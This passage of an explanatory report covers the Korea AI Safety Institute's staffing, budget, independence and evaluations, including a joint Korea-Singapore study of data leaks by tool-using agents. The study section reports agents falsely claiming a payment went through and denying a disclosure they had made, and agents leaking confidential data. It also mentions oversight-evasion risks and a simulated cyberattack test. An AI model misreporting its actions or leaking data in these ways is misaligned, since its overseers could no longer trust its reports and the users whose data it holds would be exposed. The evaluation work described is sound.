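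| Japan | 31, to rise to 60 in 2026 | "Related staff", not defined further | Over 80 billion |

Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reported that Britain had 200 AI safety evaluation staff, the United States 34 and South Korea "only six". The British figure is wrong because it counts everyone at the country's institute, while the Korean figure excludes the institute's director, its policy, research and support sections, and one of the evaluation office's seven members.

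Using the British institute's 100 or more technical staff instead of 200 is fairer but still not quite right, because Korea AISI also has a research section, whose researchers would presumably count as technical staff under the British definition. As a rough comparison of whole institutes, if Korea AISI had reached the 30 or so people it planned in 2024, the British institute would be about seven times as large, not 33 times. But 30 was a target, and Lee's figures as 김 reported them do not include Korea AISI's total staff.

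Budgets are a better comparison, because the Korean and British figures both seem to cover an entire institute. Britain's budget is almost 14 times South Korea's. The American budget is only 2.6 times South Korea's, a much smaller gap than the one in staff, which is 34 to six. Japan's figure is about nine times South Korea's, but it depends on a supplementary budget and may include work outside the Japanese institute. So Lee was right that South Korea spends less than the other three, though the staff numbers exaggerate the difference.

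The comparison of computing power is even looser. Lee's office set the five Korean servers against Britain's priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion, which the British institute shares with other users. Lee's office also objected more directly that five servers are too few to thoroughly test models with trillions of parameters or models that run without safeguards. This matters most for openly available models, which the institute has to run on its own or rented machines.

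Independence alone would not solve these shortages, because the institute would still rely on government money, and the government was spending far more on building AI than on making it safe. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October 2026, another Democratic Party lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, criticised the ministry's plans for 2027. The plans included over 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure, from a total ministry budget of 9.43 trillion won (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*), and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust (Edaily, 2026, *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)*). The 27.4 billion won is for the whole field, so the institute can expect only part of it. Edaily also reported that the ministry would announce safety measures in December.

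Lee Jeong-heon had a stronger case on appointments. An institute that competes with AI companies for a handful of specialists needs to make offers quickly and pay well, which is easier without a parent organisation's pay scales. The 2024 rule on royalties was meant to help ETRI with this problem. Two years later the evaluation office still had only seven people, so either the rule was not enough or the institute lacked the funds to use it.

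The institute's staff numbers don't show whether its judgement is independent. ETRI has a plausible conflict of interest because it develops AI models and works with Korean companies, but in 김's account, Lee cited no case of ETRI blocking an appointment or interfering with an evaluation. Separating the institute from ETRI would leave the larger conflict in place, because the science ministry funds the growth of the Korean AI industry and, under the present law, would remain responsible for the institute that tests the industry's models. To protect the evaluators' judgement, parliament would have to limit the ministry's influence as well as ETRI's, for example by giving the director a fixed term and the institute the right to publish results without approval.

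Kim's article contains no reply from ETRI or the ministry. The reporter telephoned Kim Myuhng-joo, who said that Britain had the most advanced evaluation technology and that South Korea was strengthening its own to catch up. He also called the safety institutes of various countries "objective" national bodies whose tests could inform decisions about whether to restrict a model. He neither supported nor opposed separating the Korean institute from ETRI.

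Five days earlier, Kim had suggested that South Korea might evaluate American and Chinese AI systems as a third party if the two countries could not inspect each other's. Independence would matter a great deal in that role, because both governments would have to trust an institute whose host and ministry have their own interests in AI. Kim called the idea no more than a hope, and said that South Korea would first need frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*).

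## The Korea AI Safety Institute's first evaluations

Korea AISI began testing models in January 2025, soon after it opened. By April 2026 it had tested 42 Korean and foreign models but had published results for only one named model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. Its most detailed public work is a joint study with Singapore on how AI agents leak data, in which the models are anonymous.

### From a named risk to a test

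According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*, the institute first identifies and classifies risks serious enough for the state to manage. It then works with companies, universities and research bodies to develop a framework of indicators, standards and methods for each risk. Finally, it builds datasets and tools and uses them to evaluate models. The institute gives two examples of such risks: a model that could help someone develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight by bypassing safety mechanisms, deceiving people or copying itself without consent.

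An evaluator might use a model's ability to correct mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure as an indicator of the weapons risk. Specialists would write questions containing such mistakes, and the evaluator would compare the model's answers with what a novice could find by searching. The institute's description includes no such worked example and no score above which a model counts as too dangerous.

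The first step was still under way at the end of 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, had been discussing an "AI Risk Map" with Korea AISI since July. The map sorts risks by cause, stage and the people or organisations involved. In December, IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) described the map as forthcoming, so Korea AISI had tested models for most of a year without a finished version.

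The last step is changing because of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In a November 2026 interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that evaluators learn little from fixed questions about what an agent will do, so they have to watch it work in a virtual environment. In a cyberattack test, for example, the agent must find a weakness, get into a system and reach a target. Such tests take longer and need many repetitions, which makes them expensive for an institute with few servers.

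### Joint tests with other countries

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes runs joint tests mainly to improve testing methods. According to Korea AISI's slides on the network, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the programme when it began in November 2024. The first test was on a Llama 3 model, and the programme used Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect software.

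Korea AISI took part in the third test, which evaluated agents, in 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the other participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and Britain. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

In that test, agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The test data also looked fake, with email addresses such as bob@example.com and websites that were obviously running on the tester's own machine. Agents tended to assume the situation was artificial, which made it hard to predict how they would behave in a real one. Because of these two problems, the Korean and Singaporean institutes built a more realistic test together.

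### Agents that leak data

The two institutes published their full results in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday office, customer service and personal tasks, six designed by each institute. In one, an assistant arranges a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also mention that the assistant's employer may sue the other company, information that only the employer's staff should receive.

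Each institute ran every task ten times with each of three models, making 720 runs. The agent repeatedly reasoned about what to do, used a tool such as email or a database, and read the result. A fourth model played the user and, with separate instructions, judged the record of each run. It answered specific yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the task correctly and whether it had handled the data safely. If an agent never sent an email, the judge was supposed to skip questions about the email's contents, so that failing at the task would not count as being safe.

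This table combines the results for all 12 tasks, excluding 17 runs that exceeded Singapore's step limit. The safety column also excludes runs in which the judge had no safety question to answer.

| Model | Tested by | Fully correct (%) | Fully safe (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | Singapore | 54.3 | 49.1 | 19.0 |
| A (closed) | South Korea | 55.8 | 48.7 | 17.5 |
| B (closed) | Singapore | 66.1 | 80.9 | 47.8 |
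| B (closed) | South Korea | 50.8 | 77.5 | 33.3 |
| C (open) | Singapore | 57.1 | 46.4 | 21.4 |
| C (open) | South Korea | 46.7 | 43.1 | 22.5 |

These measures are strict because a single mistake fails a run. In each institute's runs of each set of tasks, the models met at least 74% of the correctness criteria and at least 80% of the safety criteria. But a single mistake can be serious, such as sending a password to the wrong person.

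Agents could complete a task correctly and still handle data unsafely. In one task, a customer with a late order pressed the agent for suppliers' names and prices, which it was not allowed to reveal. In every one of Singapore's runs, models A and C met all the correctness criteria but failed at least one safety criterion. Model B met all the safety criteria and 96.7% of the correctness criteria, so the task did not force agents to choose between correctness and safety. In South Korea's runs of a Korean task on reporting security weaknesses, all three models met at least 97% of the correctness criteria, but only 10% of runs were fully safe. Agents often collected more information than they needed or passed it to people who should not have had it.

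Some agents also misreported what they had done. One agent booking a flight clicked "Pay", reported that the payment had gone through and added two flights to a calendar, although the browser still showed the payment form. Another noted that it must not disclose internal risk flags on a customer's account to the customer, disclosed them, and then reported that it had not. A company that checked only the agents' final messages would have missed both failures.

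The two institutes' scores differ because each built its own version of the tools and the simulated user. Model B's share of fully correct and safe runs was 14.5 percentage points higher in Singapore's tests than in South Korea's. The models ranked in the same order in both countries on safety and on the combined measure, but not on correctness. The safety rankings therefore seem more reliable than the percentages.

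An earlier version of the test, reported in January in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), had larger problems. It covered 11 tasks and a partly different set of models. The best model was fully correct and safe in 39% of Singapore's runs but 8% of South Korea's. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the judge on 18% of the safety criteria in both countries. By June, disagreement on safety had fallen to 0.5% in Singapore and 4.7% in South Korea. The simulated user was still unreliable at times. In one flight booking, it invented a confirmation number and flight details for a booking that the agent could not verify, and the agent carried on as if they were real.

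### The Kanana evaluation

On 29 December 2025 the science ministry announced the country's first safety evaluation of a Korean AI model, which Korea AISI carried out with TTA. Kanana Essence 1.5, Kakao's multimodal model, scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports this ranking but not the scores or the margin.

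The evaluation used AssurAI, a Korean dataset of 11,480 items. Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssurAI* that most safety datasets are in English and miss risks specific to Korean society. Kim has said that even a single model's safety results may differ between English and Korean.

AssurAI covers 35 risks, including violence, hate speech, privacy violations and users' loss of independent judgement. About 83% of the items test text, and the rest test images, video and audio. Some are direct questions, while others give the model a role to play or lead it towards a dangerous subject over several turns. Research laboratories wrote about a tenth of the items as examples, and crowd workers recruited by the data company Selectstar produced the rest. Three people labelled each item independently, and specialists looked for errors and bias.

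In the dataset's pilot test, another AI model rated the answers of four openly available models from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe):

| Model | Mean safety score |
|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | 3.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.87 |
| Mistral (version not given) | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.30 |

The top three models' scores did not differ statistically significantly, but Llama 3.1 was clearly last. Lim and colleagues suggest that it relied more on context and less on explicit refusals, so its low score may partly reflect how it answered. Beating Llama 3.1 on AssurAI is not very impressive, since EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, and Qwen 2.5 would have been harder to beat.

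Kanana was compared with two well-known open models, Mistral 0.3 and Llama 3.1, which came out in May and July 2024, about a year and a half before the ministry announced the result. Kanana was safer than both on these tests. That is useful to a Korean company choosing among the three, but it doesn't show how Kanana compared with the leading models of late 2025.

Kakao's part in building AssurAI is a further reason to treat the comparison with caution. Three of the dataset's authors worked at Kakao, and the company tried the dataset on its commercial models and sent the designers the results. It therefore knew the categories and types of question in advance, and its feedback could have led to changes in items that its models found difficult. Meta and Mistral AI had no such role. There is no evidence that Kakao trained Kanana on the items or shaped them in its own favour, and a company's help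 can make a test more realistic. But a comparison on new questions that none of the three developers had seen would be much stronger evidence.

A small Kanana model that reads images did badly on the Korean version of ETRI's HoliSafe-Bench. This does not contradict the ministry's result, because the model and the kind of test were different, but it shows why one favourable comparison is not enough to establish whether a company's models are safe.

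Kakao has since used AssurAI to promote its newer models. In August 2026 it tested two small Kanana-2 models on its own evaluation platform and ranked both first in their size groups. Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety* gives both models' scores as 0.70, against 0.68 and 0.66 for Google's Gemma and 0.58 and 0.62 for Alibaba's Qwen. The leads over Gemma are small, given that Kakao ran the test and helped build it.

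### Forty-two models without scores

In May 2026 Korea AISI published a list of the 42 models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gave the models' names and what the institute had tested them for, but no results. ZDNet Korea reported in June that this secrecy had led some people to question what the institute was achieving. People in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to expose differences between foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the science ministry's programme to develop the country's own foundation models. The institute had also run safety tests for that programme, so poor results could have embarrassed its own ministry.

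Kim responded that the institute would publish as much as possible from future evaluations unless the company concerned refused, and might omit some models' names if a company asked. Korea AISI had posted the Singapore report on its website on 15 June. ZDNet Korea described it as effectively Korea AISI's first report with detailed figures, although Singapore's institute had published figures from both countries five months earlier.

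Kim's promise is an improvement, but it lets companies hold back bad results, which could make Korean AI look safer than it is. The institute could reduce this problem by continuing to list every model it tests and naming the companies that refused publication. Anonymous results like those in the Singapore report help other testers improve their methods, but they are of little use to a hospital or bank deciding which model to buy.

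### Testing before release

In August 2026 the science ministry confirmed that none of the 42 evaluations had taken place before the model's release. According to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive models before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was evaluating models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, with their participation. The White House had also discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models.

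A British example reported by Money Today shows why early access is useful. Britain's institute received an OpenAI model before its release and tested it on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. A developer that learns this before release can strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release. After release, the developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open model that people have downloaded.

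The ministry answered that governments very rarely evaluate commercial models and publish the results. It counted only two such cases in Britain, both joint projects with the United States, and none in Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia. South Korea had published the Kanana evaluation. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of secrecy, but the criticism was that the tests came too late, and publishing the results does not make up for that. Britain also published a report on its early test of the OpenAI model. The ministry did not say whether it would introduce a system like the American one.

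Agreements with three leading developers could eventually give the institute earlier access:

| Company | Date in 2026 | Korean signatory | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April | Science ministry | Safety frameworks and testing methods |
| OpenAI | 17 June | Korea AISI | Evaluation methods, benchmarks and tests in Korean |
| Anthropic | 18 June | Science ministry | Red team testing of agents, misuse risks in Korean and cybersecurity |

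The reported terms do not include a right to test models before release. 김 (2026) reported in *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대* that the OpenAI agreement left specific projects and dates to later talks. It was OpenAI's fourth agreement with a national institute, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. All three Korean agreements were in place when the ministry confirmed in August that it had no pre-release evaluation to report.

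Cooperation could also help the government apply the AI Basic Act, which places additional duties on developers whose models reach a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Officials need developers' help to check how much computation a model required. No model was subject to those duties in June 2026, according to *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026).

In his November interview, Kim said that the institute had taken part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly started using AI. This seems to contradict the ministry's August statement, but Kim and the ministry were probably referring to different kinds of assessment. A pre-release evaluation takes place before a developer makes a model available to anyone. An organisation can also have a model assessed before using it in a particular service, even if the model has been on the market for months. The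 National Assembly's assessment fits this second description well. Kakao's is harder to classify because Kakao both develops and uses models. 김's article does not give the model or the date, so Kakao's assessment could also have taken place after August.

Kim's other remarks support this explanation. He said the institute still had to secure access to models before release, and that companies do not give it access just because it wants to test their products. He hoped to gain access through diplomacy and new rules while improving the institute's ability to test. He also asked the government for a testing facility cut off from outside networks, which Korean companies could share. Even with early access, the institute would have no power to block a release.
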